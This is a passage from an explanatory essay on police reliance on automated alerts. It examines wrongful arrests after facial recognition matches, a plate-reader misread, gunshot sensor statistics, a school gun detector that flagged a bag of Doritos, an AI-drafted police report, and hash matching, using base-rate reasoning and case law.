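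This distinction is sound if the file records something that a person has established and could explain in court. But the FBI also runs its own facial recognition searches, and a match from those searches would need as much checking as Kilmer's.

Kilmer also claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. He argued that Osorio could not cite any earlier case holding that an officer may not base probable cause on facial recognition alone. Meredith replied that earlier rulings against relying on unreliable evidence, and against obtaining arrests through recklessly false statements, were close enough to establish the right. He added that this was an obvious case, in which any reasonable officer would recognise that the conduct was illegal without a precedent. He imagined a detective who walks down the street after a bank robbery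 and asks a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, about each passer-by. When the ball gives an encouraging answer, the detective applies for a warrant and tells the court that he used investigative tools.

Meredith accepted that facial recognition is probably more reliable than the toy, but objected to trusting either without question. His comparison leaves out the strongest argument for the police, that a good program with a clear image may pick the right person more often than not, whereas the toy's answer is worthless. Since the Supreme Court required only a "fair probability" in *Florida v. Harris*, another officer might argue that a match from a well-tested program is enough. Kilmer would struggle to make that argument because the two men apparently did not look alike and his department had told him that a match was not enough. Breaking an internal policy does not by itself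 violate the Constitution, but Meredith treated the policy as evidence of what Kilmer knew.

The ruling lets the lawsuit continue, but Kilmer could still win immunity if the evidence favours him more than Osorio's account does. Officers can ask for judgment again later on the ground that the undisputed facts favour them. Detective LaShauntia Oliver made such a request after Porcha Woodruff sued her in a federal court in Michigan, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported Woodruff's opposition.

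### Evidence that pointed the other way

In other lawsuits, the people arrested say that the police already had evidence in their favour or could easily have obtained it. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, sued the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives, Lucas Heck, for $10 million on 15 September 2026. Lipps says she had never visited North Dakota (Agraz, 2026, *Tennessee Grandmother Jailed Nearly Six Months After AI Facial Recognition Match*). A woman had been using false identification to steal from banks around Fargo. An investigator in West Fargo, which has its own police department, ran a facial recognition search and got a social media photograph of Lipps as a lead. The information reached Heck, who asked for the arrest warrant.

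Wendela writes in *Tennessee Grandmother's $10M Lawsuit Exposes the Risks of AI Policing* that the match connected Lipps with a fake ID used in the thefts, not with a confirmed image of the thief. If so, the software could have correctly matched the face on the card and still have given Heck no information about who was carrying it. Lipps also alleges that she did not resemble the woman in the surveillance footage and that no bank witness had identified her. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, Heck could rely on what the West Fargo investigator knew, but by Lipps's account the investigator knew only that the software had produced a lead.

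Federal marshals arrested her at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was looking after four children. She spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail waiting for officers to take her to North Dakota, then about two more in jail there. She was released on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee during the thefts. By then, she says, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. Investigators can often get bank records within days with a court order, so it is hard to see why nobody looked for them before the arrest.

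In September 2023, guards at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger because its facial recognition software had matched him with a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, Richard Jager, a newly qualified police officer, found that Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Jager telephoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that they could check his fingerprints. Jager suggested that Killinger had got the licence through an accomplice at the state's motor vehicles department.

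When Killinger's lawyers questioned him under oath in January 2026, Jager took full responsibility. He said that an arrest based on facial recognition required corroboration and that he had none. He also testified that he had made such arrests before, as many as hundreds of times, in line with the department's practice. The department had no policy on facial recognition. Killinger's lawyers allege that Reno's officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests in this way and that the city is liable for failing to train them. Jager appears to have done what his department expected, unlike Kilmer, who had ignored a written warning if Osorio is right.

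Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* reports conflicting evidence about the casino's software. Its security director testified that about 10% of matches were false positives. A former guard said the rate was as high as half, and that he saw up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100%. The arrest was unjustified even if the lower figure is right. If 90% of alerts were correct, then before anyone looked at Killinger's licence, there was a 90% chance that he was the banned man. Suppose an innocent man is 100 times as likely as the banned man to carry a genuine licence in a name other than the banned man's, which seems a cautious estimate. The licence then reduces that chance to about 8%.

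A Reno detective, Monique Sheahan, later compared Killinger with body-camera footage of the banned man. She saw that they were different people and found no evidence of a conspiracy. According to court records, a superior ordered her not to write up her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful. The casino has settled with Killinger, and his lawyers have asked the judge to hold the city liable without a trial.

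The investigation of Robert Dillon began with poor photographs of a suspect. Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, tried to persuade a girl under twelve to leave with him. Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), drawing on Dillon's lawsuit, recounts that the responding officer photographed the security video on a screen with his mobile phone instead of taking a copy. The man's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched with those photographs and reported a 93% match with Dillon, who lived 300 miles away.

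Dillon's car had not passed any of the licence-plate readers in Jacksonville Beach within 48 hours of the incident. A manager knew the suspect as a regular customer. The suspect had collected food ordered in advance, so the restaurant probably had an account name and payment details, but the lawsuit alleges that the police never asked for them. When an officer called Dillon that December, he denied involvement and described a surgical scar running from his hairline to his nose. Deputies arrested him in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges more than two months later, after his lawyer showed that he had been at work on the day of the incident.

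In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Dillon's lawyers say police let an error-prone system "stand in for an investigation". That may be slightly unfair, because the police did look for other evidence. For example, they searched the plate-reader records, but they appear to have ignored the fact that the search found nothing. This did not prove that Dillon was innocent, since he might have come in someone else's car, but it did make the match less likely to be right. The match was even less likely to be right given that a manager recognised the suspect as a regular.

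### Why a line-up adds so little

The strongest evidence against Dillon, apart from the match, was a photo line-up. According to the police report, as described in Action News Jax's *AI, Wrong Guy*, officers showed two witnesses pictures of Dillon and several similar-looking people, and both picked Dillon. Two eyewitness identifications are normally powerful evidence, but they are much weaker when software has chosen the suspect because he resembles the offender.

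Suppose there is a 50% chance that a candidate is the offender, and a witness looks at his photograph alongside five others. If he is guilty, she picks him 60% of the time. If he is innocent and looks no more like the offender than the other five do, she picks him 10% of the time. She is therefore six times as likely to pick him if he is guilty. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 1 by six gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of about 86%, that a candidate she picks is the offender.

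Now suppose facial recognition found the candidate. If he is innocent, he is on the list because he looks like the offender, so the witness might pick him 40% of the time instead of 10%. An identification is then only 1.5 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent, and it raises the probability that he is guilty from 50% to 60%. These figures are invented, but the ratio must fall whenever an innocent candidate looks more like the offender than the other people in the line-up.

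| Chance before the line-up | Witnesses who pick him | Chance afterwards, ordinary suspect (ratio 6) | Chance afterwards, lookalike (ratio 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | one | 86% | 60% |
| 50% | two | 97% | 69% |
| 10% | one | 40% | 14% |
| 10% | two | 80% | 20% |

The rows for two witnesses overstate the probability of guilt, because they assume that the witnesses err independently. With a lookalike, whatever fooled one witness will probably fool the other. The results also depend heavily on the starting figure. Given a blurred photograph of a screen and an offender who may not have been in the database, 10% is arguably a fairer starting figure for Dillon than 50%. Two witnesses would then leave him four times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

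Police could improve the line-up by choosing other faces that resemble the offender as closely as the candidate does. The people beside Dillon were "similar-looking", according to the report, but an officer who picks a few men of the right age and build is unlikely to find faces as close as the best match in a database of tens of millions. Such a line-up would protect innocent candidates better, but it would also make it harder for witnesses to recognise a guilty one.

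Another officer's opinion of the photographs has much the same weakness. A Georgetown University report recommends that two analysts independently choose the same photograph before police treat it as a possible match, according to the Lincoln Journal Star. European Union law also has a two-person rule for some biometric matches. A second reviewer should catch careless mistakes, such as accepting a candidate who plainly looks different, as Osorio allegedly did, but can't do much about a lookalike, because both analysts are judging appearance.

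Evidence of where someone was does not have this problem. If the McDonald's order had been in Dillon's name, that would have been very hard to explain unless he was involved, no matter how closely he resembled the man in the video. An order in someone else's name would have given the police a better suspect.

### One tool among several

Police chiefs who use facial recognition mostly agree that a match is not enough for an arrest. Teresa Ewins, then the chief in Lincoln, told her city council, "You need a lot more than a hit on facial recognition." Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, calls the technology a small part of an investigation. His office ran the search that produced Dillon's name, but he says he cannot speak for what the Jacksonville Beach police did with the result. In News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology*, Robert Swanson, the police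 chief of Middleburg Heights, Ohio, says a match is not evidence and only gives officers direction, though it can give them in minutes what used to take weeks or months.

One of his department's shoplifting cases shows the technology working as he describes. Officers ran a facial recognition search on images from a shop's cameras and compared the results with a driving licence photograph. They arrested the man two weeks later, after he had, according to the police, returned to the same shop in the same clothes. His return was evidence that did not come from the software.

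*State v. Tolbert*, decided by an Ohio appeals court (Calabrese, 2025), is a better test of the police argument because the crime was so serious. According to the opinion, street cameras in Cleveland recorded a man shooting another in the back in February 2024 and then running towards 403 East 152nd Street. Six days later, detectives watching live video of the area saw a man with a similar build, hairstyle, clothes and walk leave that address for a shop. They sent pictures from the shop's cameras to a fusion centre, an intelligence office that serves many police agencies. The centre's search with Clearview's software led them to Tolbert. They then learned that he was on parole and that his registered address was an apartment at 403 East 152nd Street.

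If that is right, the address is much better corroboration than a line-up. The detectives had settled on the building before they had a name, and a stranger who resembled the man in the shop would be very unlikely to live there. The match could still identify only the man in the shop. The detectives had linked him to the shooting by his clothes, build and walk, but Tolbert's lawyers argued that video from the night of the murder showed the suspect going in and out of a different building on the street. They also disputed that state records gave the apartment as Tolbert's parole address. Even so, the police had far more evidence against Tolbert than against Osorio or Dillon. The gunman had worn a dark tracksuit, and when officers searched the apartment, they found a black Adidas tracksuit and a pistol.

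It is hard to know how typical these cases are. Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition* reported in June 2026 that at least 15 people had been wrongfully arrested in the United States because of incorrect matches. Middleburg Heights, a suburb of 15,000 people, ran 1,377 searches in 2025, and the surrounding county ran 975 in about six months for 158 police agencies. The small number of known wrongful arrests does not show that they are rare, because most searches do not lead to an arrest and the known mistakes are mainly those that somebody could prove. Osorio, Lipps and Dillon all had work or bank records showing they were elsewhere. A person who was home alone at the time of the crime, and whom a witness had picked from a line-up, might well have pleaded guilty.

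### What the judge learns about the match

A judge who signs a warrant is supposed to be an independent check on the police, but can only assess what they put in the application. In Tolbert's case, Detective Michael Legg swore that "utilizing the Fusion center they received an identification" of the suspect, but did not say that it came from facial recognition. The centre's report had warned, in bold type, that the results were investigative leads, that officers must verify them independently, and that nobody should use them in a court filing. The NACDL's *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), a brief from an association of criminal defence lawyers, argues that Legg's wording misled the judge, because the search had returned photographs of several people.

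Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* describes how Andrew Bartholomew, a detective at the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office in Louisiana, got a warrant for Randal Reid over stolen handbags. He cited "a credible source", which was Clearview's facial recognition software. A detective in Baton Rouge then used Bartholomew's identification to get a second warrant for another theft. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent six days in jail. The sheriff's office later paid $200,000 to settle his lawsuit. A judge might reasonably take "a credible source" to mean a person who had seen something, and so would have no reason to ask about image quality or error rates.

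American courts review misleading warrant applications under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). A defendant must show that the officer made a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The court then removes the statement and decides whether the rest of the application establishes probable cause. Omissions can also count if the officer meant to mislead the judge or recklessly ignored the risk of doing so. In Ohio, the defendant must also show that including the omitted fact would have defeated probable cause.

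The judge who heard Tolbert's challenge in January 2025 excluded everything officers had found in the apartment. He compared the fusion centre to an anonymous informant whose own source admits it is unreliable. The appeals court reversed that order in September 2025 and sent the case back because the judge had never decided whether Legg's application contained false or misleading statements or omissions. It did not rule that Legg had been entitled to leave out the facial recognition search. The dispute later returned to the appeals court, where the NACDL filed its brief in April 2026.

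Both sides have a reasonable argument under *Franks*. Without the sentence about the fusion centre, Legg's application still connected the gunman with 403 East 152nd Street, but the passages the appeals court quotes do not otherwise single out Apartment 1. But if Legg had described the search fully and added that one of the people it found was on parole at the address his team was watching, a judge might well have signed the warrant anyway. The fuller account would probably not have weakened his application much, and it would have spared the prosecution more than a year of argument over whether it could use the gun.

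Police do not have to tell a judge about every tip that started an investigation, and a match need not matter if the warrant application relies entirely on other evidence. But if the officer presents the match as an identification, the judge needs to know that it came from software, how good the image was, who else was on the list and what the police did to check it. The officer should also include evidence against the match, such as the plate-reader search that found nothing in Dillon's case, so that the judge can weigh the match properly. ID Tech reports that a committee in New Jersey has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

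Police also use AI to write the reports that judges read. The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* notes that California and Utah now require officers to disclose this. A case in Arizona suggests that disclosure alone may not be much use. On 29 October 2026 a state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera near Phoenix. The trooper said Quidera had driven at more than 100 mph and smelled of alcohol. According to ABC15's *Court releases DUI suspect after AI-generated police report*, the trooper's statement ended with a notice that an AI tool called Truleo had helped generate it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account.

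Court commissioner Daniel Fenzel ordered Quidera's release because he was "unable to determine probable cause at this time". The trooper had not attached his original account, so Fenzel could not tell how much of the narrative the software had written. Prosecutors could still pursue the charges, and they did. The trooper's department defends its use of such tools in Hindustan Times' *US court releases DUI suspect after officer uses AI*, saying that officers must check each draft against body-camera recordings and other evidence and that supervisors review the reports.

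The software in this case had not picked Quidera out, and the trooper said that he had seen the speeding and smelled the alcohol himself. If the account was the trooper's own, there was plainly probable cause. Fenzel's caution is still understandable, because a program that writes police reports could add a detail typical of drunk drivers, such as bloodshot eyes, and a tired officer might not notice. But the order gives officers a reason to hide their use of AI. The trooper disclosed his use and the court released his suspect, whereas Bartholomew did not mention Clearview and got his warrant. Courts could reduce that incentive by asking for the officer's original notes or recording along with the finished report, and by treating concealment more severely than incomplete disclosure.

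## Alerts that call for an immediate response: number plates, gunshots and guns in schools

A detective with a facial recognition match usually has days to check it. Police have much less time when a camera flags a stolen car that has just driven past, or a boy outside a school who may be holding a gun. If the flag is right, people could die if police delay, and nobody could reasonably expect officers to collect bank records first. But lack of time does not explain two of the best-documented false alarms. In San Francisco, nobody made a check that would have taken a few seconds. In Baltimore County, three people checked the alert within two minutes, but police still pointed guns at a group of teenagers about 15 minutes later.

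### One wrong digit

At about 11:15 pm on 30 March 2009, Denise Green was driving her burgundy Lexus along Mission Street in San Francisco when she passed a police car with a number-plate reader, a device that photographs passing plates and compares them with a list of wanted numbers. It misread Green's plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the number of a stolen vehicle. Judge Sessions describes what happened next in his opinion in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014).

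San Francisco's police knew that the reader made such mistakes. They trained officers to look at the plate before stopping a car, to make sure that the reader had got it right, and to confirm that somebody had reported that number as stolen or wanted. Officer Alberto Esparza, in the camera car, could not check the plate himself because it was dark, the reader's photograph was too blurred to read, and he had not been able to see the plate directly. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number in case another officer could act on it. The dispatcher replied that the number was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck, but Esparza had described the car as a dark Lexus. He did not say whether anyone had looked at its plate.

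Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard all of this and then saw the Lexus go by. He noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched but didn't read the rest. He decided to make a "high-risk" stop, in which several officers typically handcuff the suspect at gunpoint, and followed Green while he waited for help. At one point he sat behind her at a red light with a clear view of her plate.

When the other officers arrived, Kim pulled Green over. At least four officers were there, and Green saw one pointing a shotgun at her. Kim handcuffed her while she knelt, and officers searched her and the car. Kim checked the full plate number only after that, and it belonged to a burgundy Lexus that nobody had reported stolen. The ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error* quotes one officer asking, "It's not a seven?" and another answering, "No, three five zero."

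Green was 47 and had no criminal record. She sued, and a trial judge dismissed her case, calling the stop a reasonable mistake made in good faith. He thought Kim could assume Esparza had looked at the plate, because Esparza had not said otherwise. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, reversed that decision in May 2014.

San Francisco did not dispute that an unconfirmed hit from the reader does not amount to reasonable suspicion, so it mattered whether Kim could reasonably take Esparza's silence as confirmation. The court accepted that officers may generally rely on one another. If Esparza had looked at the plate, misread it and passed on the mistake, Kim could reasonably have believed him. But Esparza had never claimed to have looked, and no policy made the officers in the camera car responsible for checking. A jury could therefore find that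 Kim had no good reason to treat silence as confirmation, especially as he knew the number belonged to a vehicle of a different make, model and colour.

The city's lawyers argued that the mismatch gave more reason to suspect Green, because criminals put stolen plates on other cars to avoid detection. They had a point, but the plate reader could also have misread the plate, and Kim could have found out which had happened by reading the plate's seven characters. He admitted that if he had, he would not have had reasonable suspicion.

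Urgency did not excuse Kim either. He needed several officers for a stop at gunpoint, so he had to wait for them anyway. The most forceful responses often take time to organise, and someone can use that time to check the flag.

The Ninth Circuit held that a jury should decide whether the stop was lawful, whether it had become an arrest without probable cause and whether the officers had used excessive force. It refused Kim qualified immunity at that stage, but did not find him or the city liable. In practice, an officer who passes on a flag should say whether he has checked it. Esparza could have said just as quickly, "The reader gave this number, and I couldn't see the plate," and Kim would have known that the check was up to him.

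### Gunshot sensors

Gunshot sensors give police only a sound and a place, whereas a number-plate reader flags a particular car. The best-known system, ShotSpotter, uses outdoor microphones to detect and locate possible gunfire. Police in more than 180 American cities use it. Its maker, SoundThinking (2026), counted 200,876 published alerts in 2025, or about 550 a day.

Officers who respond to gunshot alerts often find nothing. Chicago's inspector general concluded in 2021 that ShotSpotter alerts "rarely produce evidence of a gun-related crime", rarely lead officers to stop anyone, and even less often lead them to recover evidence of a gun crime during a stop. Tuccille (2026), in *Roanoke Removes Gunshot Detectors Months After Approving Them*, quotes this conclusion alongside a newer report by Jonathan Hofer of the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank. Hofer reports that Chicago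 officers made more than 40,000 fruitless trips in less than two years, which took over 20,000 hours of patrol time, or about half an hour each.

Chicago has since stopped using ShotSpotter, though CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program* reported in November 2026 that the city was revising a plan to test the technology again.

The newest figures come from Ramjee and Wong (2026), who studied 5,853 Detroit alerts from February 2018 to November 2022 in *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech*. Police recovered at least one gun after 798 of the alerts, or about 14%, and made an arrest after two. Other researchers are still reviewing the study. But Detroit's police chief, Todd Bettison, told one meeting in 2026 that ShotSpotter had led to 256 arrests in the previous year, and told another that it had led to 78. He and the researchers are presumably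 counting different things, since an alert might contribute to an arrest weeks later without the records linking the two. The department did not answer when the researchers asked which of its own figures was right. The council narrowly renewed the contract on 30 June, as Kinchen (2026) reported in *Detroit City Council extends contract with controversial ShotSpotter program*.

None of these figures is a positive predictive value. A real shot may leave no trace if it hits nobody and the gunman drives away, so the share of alerts that produce evidence probably understates the share that are correct. But a gun that officers find near an alert may not have been fired recently. Hofer writes of "false-positive rates" above 80% in major cities, but he seems to mean the share of alerts that came to nothing. The earlier base-rate calculation used the term differently.

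Even so, the figures are good enough to distinguish between sending a patrol car to an alert and stopping someone near it. Sending a car mostly uses half an hour of the city's time, and that may be worth doing many times over to reach one person who has been shot. Stopping someone burdens that person, and the alert gives very little reason to choose him. Suppose that 20% of alerts are real shootings and that officers find four people in the street. Even if the gunman always stayed at the scene, each of the four would, on average, have only a 5% chance of having fired a shot.

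Officers therefore need something that connects a person with the shot. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), the Seventh Circuit weighed an alert together with emergency calls. Calls can be excellent corroboration, depending on what the caller noticed. A caller who reports a loud bang may have heard the same firework that the microphones picked up, so the call mainly confirms that there was a noise. But a caller who saw a man in a red jacket put a gun in his waistband gives officers evidence that microphones can't, and a reason to stop one person instead of another.

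The sensors may also reduce the number of such calls. According to Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026), the Detroit study found that ShotSpotter deterred people from reporting gunshots and had no measurable effect on officers' average response time. If residents stop calling because they assume the microphones have picked up the shot, police will get more alerts with nothing to support them.

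### Kenwood High School

Some schools use software that looks for guns in the video from their existing security cameras. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced a system from Omnilert, a Virginia company, in 2023 and had connected more than 7,000 cameras to it by the following spring. When the software flags an object, Omnilert's staff look at the image first. If they think the object could be a gun, they forward the alert to the school system, whose safety staff either validate it and call the police or cancel it. Principals also receive the alerts, but only for awareness, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

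On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice, waiting for a ride home and eating a bag of Doritos. The school system's update gives the main times below, and The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, reported the same times. The dispatch time comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026, which IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* describes.

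| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sends an alert to five people in the school system and ten in the county police |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 pm | Police dispatch officers, according to the lawsuit |
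| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

The verification worked. The software had flagged Allen's hand and the bag as a possible gun, and Omnilert's reviewer had let the alert through, but the county's three reviewers recognised the mistake in about two minutes. Everyone who had received the alert was then automatically notified of the cancellation.

The principal, Kate Smith, missed the cancellation. According to The Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that she opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could lead someone to overlook the separate text announcing the cancellation. Smith tried to contact safety staff, and she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode the cancellation. If the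 inspector general is right, she could not have done so deliberately, because she didn't know about it.

The lawsuit alleges that Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot of Allen and that the officer forwarded it to the police. A screenshot would not show any later change to the alert. According to the school system, the first officer to arrive was responding to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". So an image that three reviewers had already rejected had become a report of an armed person, and the doubt had been lost, much as it was when Esparza radioed a number he had not been able to check.

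At least six police cars came. According to the students, eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn, then ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them (Simpson, 2026, *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*). When they found nothing, one officer said, "It's the Omnilert." Police video shows the officers gathering round the picture afterwards and several concluding that it looked more like a bag than a weapon (WMAR-2 News, *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*). The lawsuit claims that the officers had the picture before they drew their guns but hadn't looked at it. If that is true, they made the same mistake as Kim at the red light.

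The police department is in a weaker position than its officers at the scene, because its own sergeant was one of the three people who cancelled the alert, and ten people in the department had received the alert. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, the police can justify a stop by what a colleague knew, so it would be odd if they could ignore a colleague's knowledge that there was no gun.

### What the alert was worth

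According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. The system's record over two years suggests a much lower probability. The inspector general found that Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one in 2,500 of the software's original flags required a call. Guns very rarely appear in front of the 7,000 school cameras, so most flags are false alarms, as one would expect from the base-rate calculation.

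The lawsuit describes these results as a false-positive rate of more than 99%. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, fairly objects that the software was not necessarily wrong each time, because some alerts involved replica guns or other objects that deserved a closer look. But for deciding whether to send armed police, the share of alerts that needed them matters more, and it was below 1%. A score of 90% could be the true chance of a gun only if alerts with that score were right far more often than the rest.

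Omnilert's reviewers have reason to forward doubtful images, because the company says that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome and the county has its own people to catch errors. Forwarding them makes sense as long as everyone understands that the company's approval means only "this could be a gun". A principal who knows that a trained reviewer has looked at the image may take the approval to mean more.

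Smith may also have seen fewer false alerts than the central staff. Engel puts the number of false positives across the county at 12 a day (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The safety office would see all of these, but if they were spread evenly over 165 schools, a principal would see only about one every two weeks and might still find it alarming.

### The replies and the changes

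At first, the company, the school system and the police each defended their own part. Omnilert said its system had "operated as designed" by sending a possible threat to people for review. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The police said their officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

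Each organisation's reply is defensible if its step is considered alone. The software found something that looked a bit like a gun, the reviewers rejected it, and the officers went to a report of a weapon. But none of the replies from that October explains why armed police still came at 7:23 in response to a warning the reviewers had withdrawn at 7:06. Omnilert came closer to explaining this after the students sued, when it apologised to them and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system and the police declined to comment on the lawsuit.

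Allen and his three friends are Black, and his family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none in the software, which detects objects and does not factor in race. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has also asked whether the principal would have called the police about a group of white students, a question that the finding about the software does not cover.

The county retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025. It told principals to take concerns to the school system's safety director or its director of schools. The police were to remind resource officers of the procedure for alerts after school hours. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations.

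### How to cancel an alert

Training is the weakest of these remedies, because it depends on a frightened person remembering a procedure while looking at what may be a child with a gun. The move to the app could do more, if the app shows an alert's current status with the image. At Kenwood the cancellation was a second message, and the link in the first still worked. A cancellation should replace the alert, so that anyone who opens the old link sees that reviewers rejected it, and why, before seeing the picture.

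The failure in *Herring* was different, because a county database still listed a withdrawn warrant. Omnilert's record was correct from 7:06 onwards, but the principal was working from a message that people had sent her before the correction.

A cancellation also has to reach people who were not on the original list. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the inspector general found that the school system loses control over notifications once the police are involved. No app can fix this, because people can pass an alert on to anyone by screenshot or telephone. The remedy is for whoever is about to send officers to ask whether anyone has reviewed the alert and what they decided. The resource officer or the dispatcher could have asked the safety office at any time after 7:17, while officers were getting ready or already driving.

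The county could go further and send alerts only to the reviewers until they have decided. Smith would then have received no alert about Allen's bag of Doritos, and Allen would have been left alone. But two minutes can be too long to wait when the gun is real. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds and killed a 16-year-old girl. A principal who gets the alert immediately might at least have time to lock the doors.

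It would be better to let principals see unreviewed alerts and order a lockdown, but to require a validated alert before anyone asks for armed police because of the image. A needless lockdown does some harm, but it is much less dangerous to a child than an officer who believes the child is armed. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a rival system, ZeroEyes, flagged a clarinet. Jacobs notes in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the company's human analysts are supposed to confirm each alert before it goes out.

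The case for tolerating false alarms also depends on how often the systems stop a shooting. Antioch had Omnilert too, but the gun was never visible to the cameras running the software. Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) reports little or no empirical evidence that such systems have prevented shootings in places like schools. Because shootings are rare, evidence would be hard to collect even for a system that worked, so the lack of it does not show that the systems are useless. But schools cannot yet cite lives saved as a reason for students to accept the false alarms.

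### Sending officers to look

If the three reviewers had been unsure about Allen's picture, sending an officer to look would have been sensible, but their doubt would not have been a reason for him to arrive with his gun pointed at anyone.

*Green* lists circumstances in which the Ninth Circuit has allowed police to use especially intrusive methods in a brief stop. The suspect may be uncooperative or seem likely to flee, the police may have information that he is armed, or a violent crime may have just happened or be about to happen. None applied to Green. She obeyed the officers, who suspected her only of driving a stolen car. The officers at Kenwood have a better argument, because they had a report of a weapon. The decision does not bind courts in Maryland, but judges there will probably have to consider similar facts.

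Every flag from a gun detector is a report of a weapon, so if the flag alone justified pointing guns, police could do so after every alert. In Baltimore County, fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts needed the police. At that rate, it might well be worth sending an officer to take a careful look a hundred times to find one gun, but not worth forcing a hundred groups of teenagers to their knees at gunpoint. Sooner or later, one of the teenagers would probably run. One of the Kenwood officers seemed to understand this danger when he thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem".

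Officers can also draw their guns without aiming them at anyone. San Francisco trains its police to judge the threat and, where they can, to hold their weapons at "low ready", pointing at the ground. A sergeant explained in Green's case that "the weapon should only cover what you're willing to destroy". The Ninth Circuit treated this as evidence that the officers had a less forceful option.

Police can reply that an officer with a lowered gun loses a fraction of a second if the suspect is armed, and that people who have never faced this danger should not dismiss it. But the danger depends on how likely the suspect is to have a gun, and the officers at Kenwood could have learned a good deal about that before they got close. Nineteen minutes had passed since the alert without a shot, and the boys were sitting by picnic tables with a snack. Allen could still have had a gun in his pocket, but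 officers could have kept their distance, taken cover if they were worried, and looked at the picture before deciding whether to aim at him.

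## Files and conversations flagged by online services

When an online service flags a private photograph or message, someone has to open it to find out whether the flag is right. This is an intrusion, unlike a police officer reading a number plate in public view. If the flag is wrong, a stranger sees something that an innocent person meant to keep private. The police usually have time to ask a judge first, because the file stays on a company's server, but American courts disagree about whether they have to.

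### Codes for known images

Many services look for images of child sexual abuse by hash matching. A program turns each uploaded file into a short code, called a hash value, and compares it with the hash values of images that people have already identified as illegal. Identical files always produce the same hash value, and different files almost never share one, so courts often call hash values digital fingerprints.

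An offender could avoid a match under an ordinary hash such as MD5 by changing a single pixel, because that produces a different code. Microsoft's PhotoDNA instead measures how similar pieces of a file are to pieces of known files. It can therefore detect slightly altered copies, as the Wisconsin Court of Appeals (2024) explained in a case about Snapchat user Michael Gasper.

Hash matching can't find a new image, because no list contains its code. To find new images, a company needs a classifier, a program that learns from examples to estimate whether an image or text belongs to a category such as child abuse or threats of violence. A classifier might find pictures of a child whose abuse nobody has reported, which is a strong reason to use one. But its output is a guess based on resemblance, and some innocent pictures, such as a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath, resemble illegal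 ones.

Suppose people upload 1,000,000 images, of which ten are illegal, and five of those ten are copies of known images. A hash program that wrongly matches one file in a billion will find the five copies and almost certainly flag nothing else. A classifier that detects 90% of illegal images and wrongly flags one innocent image in 10,000 will find nine of the ten, but it will also flag about 100 innocent images, so only about 8% of its flags will be correct. These figures are invented, and a company could set its classifier to flag fewer images, but when illegal images are rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong, as with the school gun detector.

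A hash match is also only as reliable as the list used to make it. If somebody adds an innocent picture to the list by mistake, every copy of that picture will produce a perfect match.

### A video that nobody had watched

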